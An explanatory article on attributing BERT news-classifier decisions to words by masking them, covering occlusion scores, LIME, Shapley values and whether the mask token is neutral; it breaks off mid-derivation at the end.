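# Explaining BERT's document classifications by masking words, and whether the mask token is neutral

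## BERT, its mask token and document classification

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for processing text that four researchers at Google published in 2018. It turns a passage into lists of numbers, rather than writing a reply as a chatbot does. A small extra layer can then use these numbers to compute an answer, such as which of four topics a news story belongs to. Labeling whole texts in this way is called document classification, and it remains one of the main uses of BERT and its descendants.

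BERT was trained on text in which a special symbol, the mask token, replaced some of the words. Researchers can use the same token to test how much a trained classifier relies on a word. They replace the word with the mask token, run the classifier again, and measure how much the prediction changes. They usually treat the size of the change as the word's importance. This assumes that the mask token carries no information about the label, and whether that is true depends a good deal on how developers train these networks.

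### From text to vectors

BERT's tokenizer first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into subwords. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "flightless", which becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs show that the piece continues a word. Hiding a word therefore requires masking all its pieces, as *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does in studying how strongly one word of a sentence affects BERT's prediction of another. Two or three mask tokens in a row may then replace a single word.

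Each token receives a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original versions. This vector is the sum of learned vectors for the token, its position, and its segment of the input. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, twelve in the smaller version. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes weights for every token over all the tokens in the input, and uses them to mix information from those tokens' vectors into its own. The vector for "bank" is therefore different near "loan" than near "river". Attention in BERT covers the tokens on both sides, so changing one token can alter the vectors of all the others.

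Every input begins with one more token, CLS (for "classification"), which doesn't correspond to any word. Attention mixes information from the whole passage into its vector too, and a classifier computes its answer from the final version of that vector.

### Pretraining by filling gaps

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses text without human labels. They used 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. In the main task, a program selects 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random, and the network predicts the original token at each selected position. In the second task, next-sentence prediction, the network uses the CLS vector to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

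During training, BERT receives the mask token, written [MASK], in place of a selected token in 80% of cases, a random token in 10%, and the original token in the remaining 10%. If "hairy" is selected in "my dog is hairy", the network usually receives "my dog is [MASK]" and occasionally "my dog is apple" or the original sentence, and the correct prediction is always "hairy". Across the whole training text, 12% of tokens are replaced with the mask token, 1.5% are replaced with random tokens, and another 1.5% are left unchanged but must still be predicted.

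Devlin and colleagues used a mixture of mask tokens, random substitutes and unchanged tokens, although using only the mask token would have been simpler. The mask token does not occur in the second stage of training, and they wanted to reduce the mismatch between the two stages. With the mixture, nothing in the input shows which visible tokens the network will have to predict, or which of them are random substitutes. The training therefore favours a useful, context-dependent vector at every position, not only at the masked ones. The unchanged tokens are there to bias the vector towards the actual word.

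The mixture made little difference after fine-tuning. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a BERT pretrained with mask tokens alone reached 84.3% accuracy, against 84.2% with the mixture. On a task of finding names in text, the mask-only version scored 94.9 against 95.4. The gap was wider, 94.0 against 94.9, when the researchers left BERT's weights unchanged and trained a separate model on its vectors. Fine-tuning evidently removes most of the mismatch on ordinary text. But the test sentences contained no mask tokens, so these scores don't measure how a fine-tuned BERT responds to one.

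BERT's mask token is a vocabulary entry with its own learned vector, like "dog" or "hairy", rather than a blank. During pretraining, BERT learns to treat that vector as a sign that a word belongs in that position and has to be predicted from the context.

### Fine-tuning a news classifier

The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the pretrained network to one task with labelled examples. AG News, a standard collection for this purpose, sorts articles into four topics (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) and offers 120,000 of them for training. To make BERT into a classifier for these topics, a developer adds one vector of 768 weights per topic, 3,072 new weights on top of the 110 million that the smaller BERT already has. If $C$ is the final CLS vector and $w_k$ the new vector for topic $k$, the topic's score is the dot product $C \cdot w_k$, and a function called softmax turns the four scores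 into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{C \cdot w_k}}{\sum_j e^{C \cdot w_j}}$$

An invented article consists of one sentence, "The club sold its striker to repay a bank loan." If its scores are 2.0 for Sports, 1.4 for Business, −1.0 for World and −1.5 for Sci/Tech, the probabilities are 0.61, 0.34, 0.03 and 0.02, and the classifier predicts Sports. If the label in the training set is also Sports, the loss is −ln 0.61, or about 0.49. Training adjusts all the weights slightly, including the pretrained ones, to reduce the loss.

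Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for the standard language tests in their paper by going through the training examples three times. One of these tests sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. Fine-tuning is short compared with the million steps of pretraining, but they warn in a footnote that without it the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence, since only next-sentence prediction has shaped it.

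During fine-tuning, BERT learns to predict an article's topic, and the standard procedure masks no words. The mask token, which appeared billions of times in pretraining, is therefore normally absent from fine-tuning, and no training example determines how it should affect the probability of a topic such as Sports.

### Encoders in current use

Networks of BERT's type, called encoders, remain in use mainly because they are cheap to run, although chatbots can also sort news articles on request. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT and two close relatives with prompts to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on AG News and three other public collections. The encoders classified about as well as the chatbots and often better, at one to two orders of magnitude lower cost and delay. The accuracy result may not generalize, because both chatbots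 are now older models and the four benchmarks are heavily used and have clean labels, which favors a fine-tuned classifier. Encoders also provide the class probabilities needed to measure how far a prediction moves when a word disappears, whereas chatbot services, as Valdes Gonzalez notes, typically return only an answer or a provider-specific likelihood figure.

The original BERT takes at most 512 tokens, roughly a page. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, were surprised by how many working systems were still built on BERT, including ones for search and for screening prompts to larger models for toxicity. Their replacement, ModernBERT, takes 8,192 tokens. It drops next-sentence prediction and raises the share of tokens selected for prediction from 15% to 30%, but it keeps the gap-filling exercise and BERT's set of special tokens. On GLUE, a common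 set of language-understanding tests, the smaller version of ModernBERT scored 88.4, against 84.7 for BERT.

Later encoders have mostly followed this pattern. *Polish ModernBERT* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues, 2026) adapted the recipe to Polish, in versions for 512 and about 8,000 tokens, and tested the longer ones on tasks such as sorting legal documents by topic. *moBERTo* (2026) continued ModernBERT's pretraining in Portuguese, still masking 30% of tokens. Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained *UltraBERT*, the newest of the group, on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. They found that masking fewer tokens improves classification, while masking more improves search. One of their smaller encoders scored 89.5 on GLUE after pretraining with 6% of tokens masked and 88.3 with 30%. They therefore trained UltraBERT on four sequences with 5% of tokens masked for every one with 50%.

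Pretraining still uses the mask token, though the amount of masked text now differs widely from one encoder to the next. DeBERTaV3, a strong classifier from 2021 that is still a standard point of comparison, was instead pretrained with replaced-token detection. A small helper network fills the masked places with plausible words, and the main network has to tell which words are substitutes. Developers then fine-tune only the main network, which has not been trained on sentences with masks even before fine-tuning. The method does not harm accuracy. In the comparison by Warner and colleagues, the large DeBERTaV3 scored 91.4 on GLUE, a point more than the large ModernBERT. Park and colleagues suspect that the substitutes are the reason, because a plausible wrong word leaves more of the context intact than a mask does.

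### What an explanation should tell

In the example of the club and its striker, the classifier's answer is Sports, at 0.61, and an editor asks which words this decision depended on. The usual answer is a heat map, which scores every word and shades it accordingly. A map with "striker" shaded dark, "club" somewhat lighter and "its" left white would satisfy most readers.

A map that highlights "striker" in a sports article could still be wrong. Suppose that most of the training articles on sport came from one news agency, whose name stood at the top of each. A classifier might then depend largely on the agency's name rather than on "striker". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which other authors call persuasiveness, from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately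 it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. For the agency classifier, a map that highlights "striker" is plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights the agency's name is faithful, even if it looks odd. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

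Asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot establish that it is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations than without them doesn't establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every heat map would be false. They also advise against scoring explanations by the correct labels, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. If the classifier had put the striker's transfer under Business, a faithful map would have to show what led to that label, and it might not highlight "striker" at all.

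A heat map is unlikely to be perfectly faithful, because it reduces a computation over millions of weights to one number per word and treats each word's contribution as independent of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumption of independence is widespread, but they don't endorse it. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

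A heat map can be tested by removing words from the document. If "striker" drove the classification, removing it should change the prediction, and removing a word with a score near zero should change little. Researchers call this test erasure. To run it on BERT, one has to choose what replaces the removed word, and the mask token is the obvious candidate.

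## How masking words shows what a classifier relied on

The simplest erasure test masks the words of a document one at a time. A program runs the classifier on the complete document and records the predicted class and its probability. It then replaces one word with the mask token, runs the classifier again and subtracts the new probability of that class from the original one. The difference is the word's occlusion score, which many papers call a leave-one-out score. The program restores the word and repeats the process for each remaining word, then ranks the words by score or displays the scores as a heat map.

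If $x$ is the document, $x_{\setminus i}$ the same document with word $i$ masked, and $p_c$ the probability of the class $c$ that the classifier predicted for $x$, the score is

$$s_i = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

The class $c$ stays the same throughout, even when masking a word makes another class more probable. The program masks all the pieces of a split word together. A document of $n$ words takes $n + 1$ runs of the classifier, so a 400-word news story takes 401. No run depends on the result of another, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

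In this invented example, a news classifier gives Sports a probability of 0.92 for the sentence "The goalkeeper signed a new contract with the club on Friday." Masking single words has the following effects (the last column is explained below).

| Masked word | Probability of Sports | Score in probability | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| goalkeeper | 0.61 | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| club | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
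| signed | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Friday | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| contract | 0.95 | −0.03 | −0.50 |

"Goalkeeper" matters most, though the classifier would still predict Sports without it. The negative score of "contract" means the classifier is more confident in Sports when the word is masked, presumably because contracts are more common in business news. Some methods drop the sign and rank words by the size of their effect, which would put "contract" above "signed". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, complain that papers often don't mention whether they kept the sign, so readers have to check the code.

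### Probability and log-odds

The drop in probability is a poor measure of a word's importance when the classifier is almost certain. Suppose masking a word lowers the probability of Sports from 0.999 to 0.99. The word's score is only 0.009, so most heat maps would leave it white, but the probability that the article belongs to some other topic has risen tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1 is called saturation.

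The usual remedy is to subtract log-odds instead:

$$s_i^{\text{log-odds}} = \ln\frac{p_c(x)}{1-p_c(x)} - \ln\frac{p_c(x_{\setminus i})}{1-p_c(x_{\setminus i})}$$

The fall from 0.999 to 0.99 now scores 2.31, more than the 2.00 of "goalkeeper". A score of 2.00 means that masking the word divided the odds of Sports by about 7.4, wherever on the scale the classifier started. Log-odds escape the flattening because they stay close to the raw scores that the classifier computes before softmax. If $z_k$ is the raw score of topic $k$, then

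$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \ln\sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$$

and with only two classes this is simply the difference between their raw scores.

Within one document, probabilities and log-odds rank the words identically, since the word whose masking leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-odds. The choice of scale matters when someone compares words from different documents, averages a word's score over many documents, or adds scores together. A drawback of log-odds is that they give a large score to a change no user would notice, such as a drop in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999. Probabilities are more useful to an editor who wants to know which articles are close to being filed elsewhere. In the documentation of SHAP, a widely used explanation library, the notebook *Using custom functions and tokenizers* converts a classifier's probabilities to log-odds before explaining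 them.

### Erasing words before BERT

The one-word test is older than BERT. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed erasing parts of a neural network's input or internal vectors and measuring the effect. They tested this on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, including a more elaborate kind called LSTMs. The networks graded sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

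Their score used neither probabilities nor log-odds but the relative change in the loss, $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label:

$$I_i = \frac{L(x_{\setminus i}) - L(x)}{L(x)}$$

(The paper's formula has the difference the other way round, but the scores in its tables only make sense with this sign.) In the most accurate of the three networks, an LSTM that reads in both directions, "masterpiece" had an average score of 104, so erasing it increased the loss by about a hundred times its original size. The same word scored 3.3 in the plain recurrent network, the least accurate. Part of such a gap can come from dividing by the original loss, which is very small for a confident network. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 scores 9.0, while a fall from 0.92 to 0.61 scores only 4.9.

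The negative scores were perhaps the more useful result. Because Li and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label, a negative score meant that a word had misled the network. "Bonehead" ranked high among these words for its use in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a sentence labeled very positive. Other misleading words described a film's plot rather than its quality, or appeared in a clause that the rest of the sentence reversed. The goalkeeper example uses the predicted label, which differs from the correct one whenever the classifier is wrong, so a negative score there means only that the word counted against the prediction.

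### When one word can stand in for another

Masking one word at a time can miss the words that matter most, especially in long documents. In another invented example, a 400-word article about a football club's finances mentions its goalkeeper once and a midfielder once, and either word is enough for the classifier to choose Sports. The probability of Sports is 0.96 with both words visible, 0.95 with either one masked, and 0.40 with both masked, at which point the classifier chooses Business instead. Each word has an occlusion score of only 0.01, although the Sports classification depends on at least one of them being visible.

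Masking one word at a time can also count the same effect twice. "Clean sheet", a match in which a team concedes no goals, points to sport only as a phrase. If the phrase raises the probability of Sports by 0.20, masking either "clean" or "sheet" removes the whole 0.20, so the two scores add up to twice the phrase's effect. One-word scores generally don't add up to the words' combined effect. They would if each word contributed separately to the output, but attention lets BERT combine words in almost any way.

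One response is to recompute the scores after every masking, since masking one word can make another more important, as Madsen and colleagues note. In the club article, masking "goalkeeper" raises the score of "midfielder" from 0.01 to 0.55. This exposes the redundancy but divides the credit arbitrarily, because whichever word is masked first gets 0.01 and the other gets 0.55. A fairer method has to consider combinations of words, but an article of 400 words has 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million triples.

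### Sets of words that flip the decision

Another approach looks for a set of words whose removal changes the predicted class, instead of using scores. Martens and Provost (2011) proposed this for text in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, several years before Li and colleagues. The later journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a set $E$ of words from document $D$ such that removing $E$ changes the class the classifier chooses for $D$, but removing any smaller subset of $E$ does not. In the club article, "goalkeeper" and "midfielder" together form such a set.

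Their search first removes each word by itself. If no single removal flips the class, it takes the word whose removal weakened the prediction most and removes it together with each other word in turn. It keeps expanding whichever set has come closest to a flip, and skips any combination that contains a set already found to flip the class. If "goalkeeper" and "midfielder" are the two words in the club article whose removal weakens the prediction most, the search takes 800 runs of the classifier to find the pair: one for the complete article, 400 for single words and 399 for pairs.

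For a linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, Martens and Provost prove that the first set of words their search finds is as small as possible. This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers such as BERT. If two words are interchangeable, each gets a low score when removed alone, so a search that starts from the highest-scoring single words may pursue other words and return a larger set.

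Martens and Provost tested the method on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, that an advertising firm wanted to classify. With sets of up to 30 words, they could explain 84% of a linear model's adult classifications, and the smallest set for a page averaged 15 words. For a nonlinear model they could explain 82%, with an average of 11 words, but the search took almost three minutes per page instead of a few seconds. Most pages had many different flip sets, which Martens and Provost took as a sign that much of the evidence was redundant. Some pages had none within the limit because they contained so many words suggesting adult content that removing 30 did not change the classification.

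A flip set is easier to act on than a heat map. Pages that the linear model had wrongly marked as adult had shorter sets than those it had marked correctly (9 words against 15), and in some cases the words showed that the model was right and the human label was wrong. One adult page that the model had missed was classified as adult after just "watch" and "bikini" were removed, which suggests that the model had learned to treat swimwear terms as evidence that a page was not adult.

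Their classifiers had an advantage over BERT because they worked on word counts. Removing a word meant setting its count to zero, which is normal because every document lacks most of the vocabulary. BERT reads a sequence of tokens, so masking fifteen words gives it fifteen mask tokens to read.

Later work has mostly changed how to search for the words to remove. Li and colleagues trained a second network to choose which words to erase from hotel reviews, and rewarded it for flipping the classification with as few words as possible. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses beam search, which builds an order for removing words and keeps several of the best partial orders at each step. Keeping more than ten brought little further gain. The paper argues that anyone who judges explanations by erasure may as well search directly for the explanation that scores best on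 that test. The argument is sound, but the test can then no longer independently check the result.

One-word scores may be nearly as good as beam search if they are recomputed as words are masked. Madsen and colleagues compared the two on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which they had trained to cope with masked text. They masked the highest-scoring words in steps, recomputed the scores each time, and measured how far accuracy fell below its level under random masking. On film-review sentences, beam search reached 56.4 points, signed one-word scores 51.6, and unsigned one-word scores 16.6. The gap between signed and unsigned scores overstates the value of the sign, because masking only the words that favour a label can push the classifier to the opposite label, which raises the score on this test.

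### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, masks random sets of words and lets a regression work out the scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, whether of texts or of images. A program makes several thousand copies of the document, hides a random selection of words in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which words were visible:

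$$f(z) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for one copy, $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ was visible and 0 if it was hidden, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is the word's score. Copies that resemble the original count more in the fit. To keep the explanation readable, the method also limits how many words can have a nonzero weight, for example to ten.

LIME runs the classifier once per masked copy, however long the document is. DIANNA, an explanation library for researchers, makes 5,000 copies by default, so it needs about twelve times as many runs as one-word masking does for a 400-word article. Many of these copies lack both "goalkeeper" and "midfielder", so the fit can capture their joint effect. If the four combinations of these two words being present or masked had equal weight in the fit, each word would score 0.28. But LIME gives more weight to copies with few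 words masked. How much more depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the classifier. The greater the difference in weight, the less the copies without either word affect the fit, and the closer both scores get to 0.01.

The weights also depend on chance, since another random selection of copies changes them somewhat. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. A straight-line formula may also not describe the classifier well, even for documents close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting how well the formula fits the copies. A cruder check is to remove all the highlighted words at once. In ELI5's *black box text classifiers*, a tutorial for another explanation library, the classifier rates Christianity (0.41) above medicine (0.38) after six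 highlighted terms, such as "kidney" and "medication", are deleted from a message.

Anyone using LIME with BERT also has to decide how to hide a word. The source code of ferret, a library for comparing explanations of language models, supports both masking and removal, and includes a comment that the two give different results.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to explanations under the name SHAP, with the words of a document as the players and the classifier's output as the payoff. Imagine starting with every word hidden and revealing them one by one in a random order. Each word changes the output by some amount when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

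$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is a set of words already visible when word $i$ appears, and $f(S)$ is the classifier's output when only those words are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

If the other 398 words in the club article stay visible, "goalkeeper" and "midfielder" can be revealed in only two orders. Revealing "goalkeeper" first raises the probability of Sports from 0.40 to 0.95, and "midfielder" then adds 0.01. In the other order, "midfielder" adds 0.55 and "goalkeeper" adds 0.01. Each word therefore adds 0.28 on average, and the two averages sum to 0.56, the full rise from 0.40 to 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.10 to each word in "clean sheet", which adds up to the 0.20 that the phrase contributes.

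Adding up to the output in this way is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee require of scores. Another is that a feature missing from the input must have a score of zero. The third is that if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are visible, the word's score must not go down. They show that only Shapley values have all three properties. The proof applies to scores that add up to the output and takes the method of hiding words as given, so it doesn't establish that one number per word is a good explanation, or that any particular way of hiding a word is right.

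Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for every subset of words. The eleven-word goalkeeper sentence would need 2,048 runs and a 400-word article more than $10^{120}$, so programs estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression can do this. If each copy is weighted by a particular formula instead of by its resemblance to the original, the fitted scores are Shapley values. The formula gives the highest weights to copies with nearly all or nearly none of their words visible.

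In their theory, $f(S)$ is the model's average output over everything the hidden words could have been, given the visible ones. If "goalkeeper" is hidden, one would fill the gap with words such as "striker", "manager" and "singer", and average the results, weighted by how often each word occurs in such a sentence. The SHAP library uses a simpler method for text. According to its documentation, the text masker replaces a hidden token with the tokenizer's mask token if there is one, and otherwise with an ellipsis. With BERT's tokenizer and the default settings, it therefore uses the mask token. The documentation also states that the masker returns a single sample, "so there is no expectation averaging". An option collapses a run of hidden tokens into one mask, which also hides how many tokens are missing.

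Shapley values thus deal with redundancy but rely on the mask token far more than one-word scores do. An occlusion score masks only one word at a time. The Shapley calculation starts with every word masked and reveals the words in random order, so on average about half of the other words are still masked when a given word is revealed. This is far more masking than BERT saw during pretraining, when mask tokens replaced only 12% of the text. LIME's copies and large flip sets raise the same problem to a lesser degree.

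### What a score claims

An occlusion score measures how much masking a word changes one classifier's output for one document. Anyone can check it by running the classifier on the document with and without the mask. The score doesn't imply that the word makes the article a sports article, or that a human reader would have relied on it.

Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation correctly showed what the classifier relied on, and this was a reason not to use the classifier.

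Some odd words reflect a real pattern, however. Martens and Provost were puzzled to find "welcome" among the reasons for classifying pages as adult, until they realised that many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Each is a word that a classifier relied on, but you need knowledge from outside the classifier to tell that "welcome" reflects how such sites are built, while "posting" is an accident of how someone collected the data.

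A word's score also applies only to the document it was measured in. "Goalkeeper" scored 0.31 in a short sentence and 0.01 in a long article, though the classifier would be the same. When Martens and Provost tried to explain their linear model with one general list of its most heavily weighted words, they needed more than 2,000 words to cover half of the pages.

A low score doesn't mean that the classifier ignored the word. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of assuming that the network treated a word as dispensable because removing it doesn't change the prediction. In the club article, the network may well have used both "goalkeeper" and "midfielder". De Cao and colleagues train a small model to predict, from the network's internal vectors, which words can be removed without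 changing the network's output.

Researchers nonetheless use occlusion scores as a standard for judging other explanations. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) lists rank correlation with leave-one-out scores among the extensively used measures of faithfulness, along with comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction after removing the words that an explanation highlights. An error in how a classifier responds to missing words can therefore also distort the assessment of methods that don't mask words. With BERT, a mask token takes the place of the removed word. The 0.31 for "goalkeeper" is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the sentence with the word and the sentence with the mask token, so it measures the word's contribution only if the mask token itself has no effect on the output.

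## What it would mean for a mask token to be neutral

Even a neutral mask token should usually change the output. When it replaces "goalkeeper" in "The goalkeeper signed a new contract with the club on Friday", it removes good evidence for Sports, so the probability of Sports should fall from 0.92. It is harder to say how far it should fall. The 0.61 in the earlier example is correct only if the classifier should give Sports that probability when somebody with an unknown job signs a contract with a club.

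### Averaging over the words that could stand there

The missing figure is the weighted average from Lundberg and Lee's theory. Suppose only four words fit the gap: "manager" with a 40% chance, "striker" with 30%, "singer" with 20% and "goalkeeper" with 10%. If the classifier gives Sports probabilities of 0.86, 0.94, 0.16 and 0.92 for the four completed sentences, the weighted average is 0.75. In this example, the mask token lowers the probability by 0.14 more than losing the word should.

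A mask token has missing-word neutrality if the output with a mask equals the classifier's average output over the words that could stand in that place. For word $i$ of document $x$ and class $c$, this means

$$p_c(x_{\setminus i}) = \bar p_c(x,i), \qquad \bar p_c(x,i) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{rest of } x)\; p_c(x_{i \to w})$$

where $x_{i \to w}$ is the document with word $w$ in position $i$. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, compute this sum with the help of a second BERT, which is pretrained but not fine-tuned. It reads the sentence with the gap, and its guesses supply the weights $P(w \mid \text{rest of } x)$. The definition extends to several masked words, with the average taken over every combination of words that could fill the gaps.

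The average is better justified than any other value because classifiers output probabilities. If a classifier assigns a probability to Sports for every complete sentence, and we know how often each sentence occurs, the laws of probability determine the probability for a sentence with a gap. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, proves that averaging is the only way of removing features that is consistent with a given distribution of data. Putting a fixed value in the gap is also consistent, but only with a distribution in which the missing feature always has that value. Treating the mask token as an ordinary filler would therefore assume a language in which every hidden word was already "[MASK]". The proof guarantees only consistency, so an inaccurate classifier's average will also be inaccurate.

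A mask that is neutral when one averages probabilities is also generally not neutral when one averages log-odds. If two equally likely words give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, their average is 0.745, or 1.07 in log-odds. Averaging the two log-odds instead gives 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. Kim and colleagues average the probabilities first and then convert the result to log-odds, and the calculations below do the same.

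Masks also reveal something about what they hide. Two mask tokens in place of "flightless" show that the hidden text was two tokens long, which rules out "hairy". *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) describes the same problem in images, where the outline of a blacked-out object can reveal what it was. So, strictly, the average should cover only words that the tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens as the hidden word.

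Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue instead that the weights should reflect how the hidden features vary in the data overall, whatever the visible ones are. In their example, two features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and a function returns the first. Suppose both are 1. If the weights depend on what is visible, revealing the second feature alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because the first must then also be 1. The second feature therefore has a Shapley value of 0.25 although the function never uses it, whereas with unconditional weights its value is zero.

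The unconditional average is hard to accept for text because it would mostly fill the gap before "signed" with "the", "of" and commas, and so test the classifier on broken sentences unlike any it was trained on. The objection also doesn't apply to scores for single words. If every other word stays in place and the classifier ignores the hidden one, the output is the same whatever fills the gap, so the word's effect is zero with either set of weights. The choice of weights matters for Shapley values and LIME, which hide many words together.

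Conditional weights have another drawback, which affects single words too. In a football article, "Premier" will almost certainly be followed by "League". The average output with "League" unknown is therefore close to the original output, even if the classifier relies heavily on the word. With a neutral mask, the score accurately measures the information lost by masking a word, which can be very little when the context makes the word easy to predict.

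### Two looser senses

Checking every plausible word in every gap takes a lot of work. Two other definitions of neutrality are easier to test because they use only averages over documents or a single artificial input.

A mask token has class-balance neutrality if masking random words doesn't change the average predicted probability of each class across many documents. It has empty-document neutrality if a document made only of mask tokens receives the classifier's average class probabilities. For example, if a news classifier gives Sports an average probability of 0.25, it should also give Sports 0.25 when the document contains only mask tokens.

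Missing-word neutrality for every set of masked words implies both. A toy example has only four reviews, each two words long and all equally common. The table shows the probability of "positive" when the mask token has missing-word neutrality.

| Review | Complete | First word masked | Second word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| great film | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| great plot | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| dull film | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
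| dull plot | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The word before "film" could be "great" or "dull", so the output with that word masked is the average of 0.95 and 0.15, which is 0.55. The outputs in every column have the same average as the outputs for the complete reviews, as class-balance neutrality requires. With both words masked, any of the four reviews is possible, so the output is the average of all four, 0.50, as empty-document neutrality requires.

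The general argument takes one line. If $X$ is a random document and $M$ the set of masked positions, then for each class $k$

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_k(X_{\setminus M})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_k(X) \mid \text{words outside } M\bigr]\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_k(X)\bigr]$$

The first equality is missing-word neutrality. The second holds because averaging the averages of groups, each weighted by its size, gives the overall average. If $M$ covers the whole document, no words are visible and the inner average is already the overall one. (A row of mask tokens still reveals the document's length, so strictly the comparison is with documents of that length.)

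The choice of words to mask must not depend on what the words are. If a program masked the first word of a toy review only when it was "great", the four outputs would be 0.55, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05, and the average would drop to 0.30 even though the mask token is perfectly neutral. Missing-word neutrality must also be established for many masks at once, since a classifier may respond correctly to one mask and badly to two hundred.

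A mask token can pass the two looser tests and still fail the stricter one. Suppose the toy classifier gives 0.30 for "[MASK] film" and 0.70 for "[MASK] plot", and nothing else changes. The average is still 0.50, and so is the output for two masks, so the mask token passes both looser tests. But "great" now has an occlusion score of 0.65 in "great film" and 0.15 in "great plot", when it should have 0.40 in both. The errors cancel in the average, but the explanation of each review is still wrong.

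The two looser senses are also largely independent of each other. Empty-document neutrality is class-balance neutrality with every word masked, at least among documents of the same length. A classifier can be neutral in that case but not when a fifth of the words are masked, or the reverse.

Whether the empty document, with every word masked, is neutral matters most for Shapley values, because they add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the complete document and the empty one. If the empty document receives the average output, the scores show how much each word contributes to the difference between this document's output and the average. Otherwise, the scores also include the difference between the average output and the output for the empty document.

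Some researchers use "neutral" for a different starting point. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which deals with simple neural networks, calls an output neutral if it is at the decision threshold, such as 0.5 for two classes. This can be far from the average output. If a spam filter gives messages an average spam probability of 0.10 and gives one message 0.30, the scores for that message add up to +0.20 measured from the average and −0.20 measured from the threshold. The positive total explains why the message looks more suspicious than most mail, and the negative total explains why the filter let it through. Both explanations are reasonable, but they require different outputs for the empty document. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns more generally that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist.

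### Splitting an occlusion score

With the average as a reference point, an occlusion score splits into the effect of the word and the effect of the mask. Writing $L(p)$ for the log-odds of probability $p$, and adding and subtracting $L(\bar p_c)$, gives

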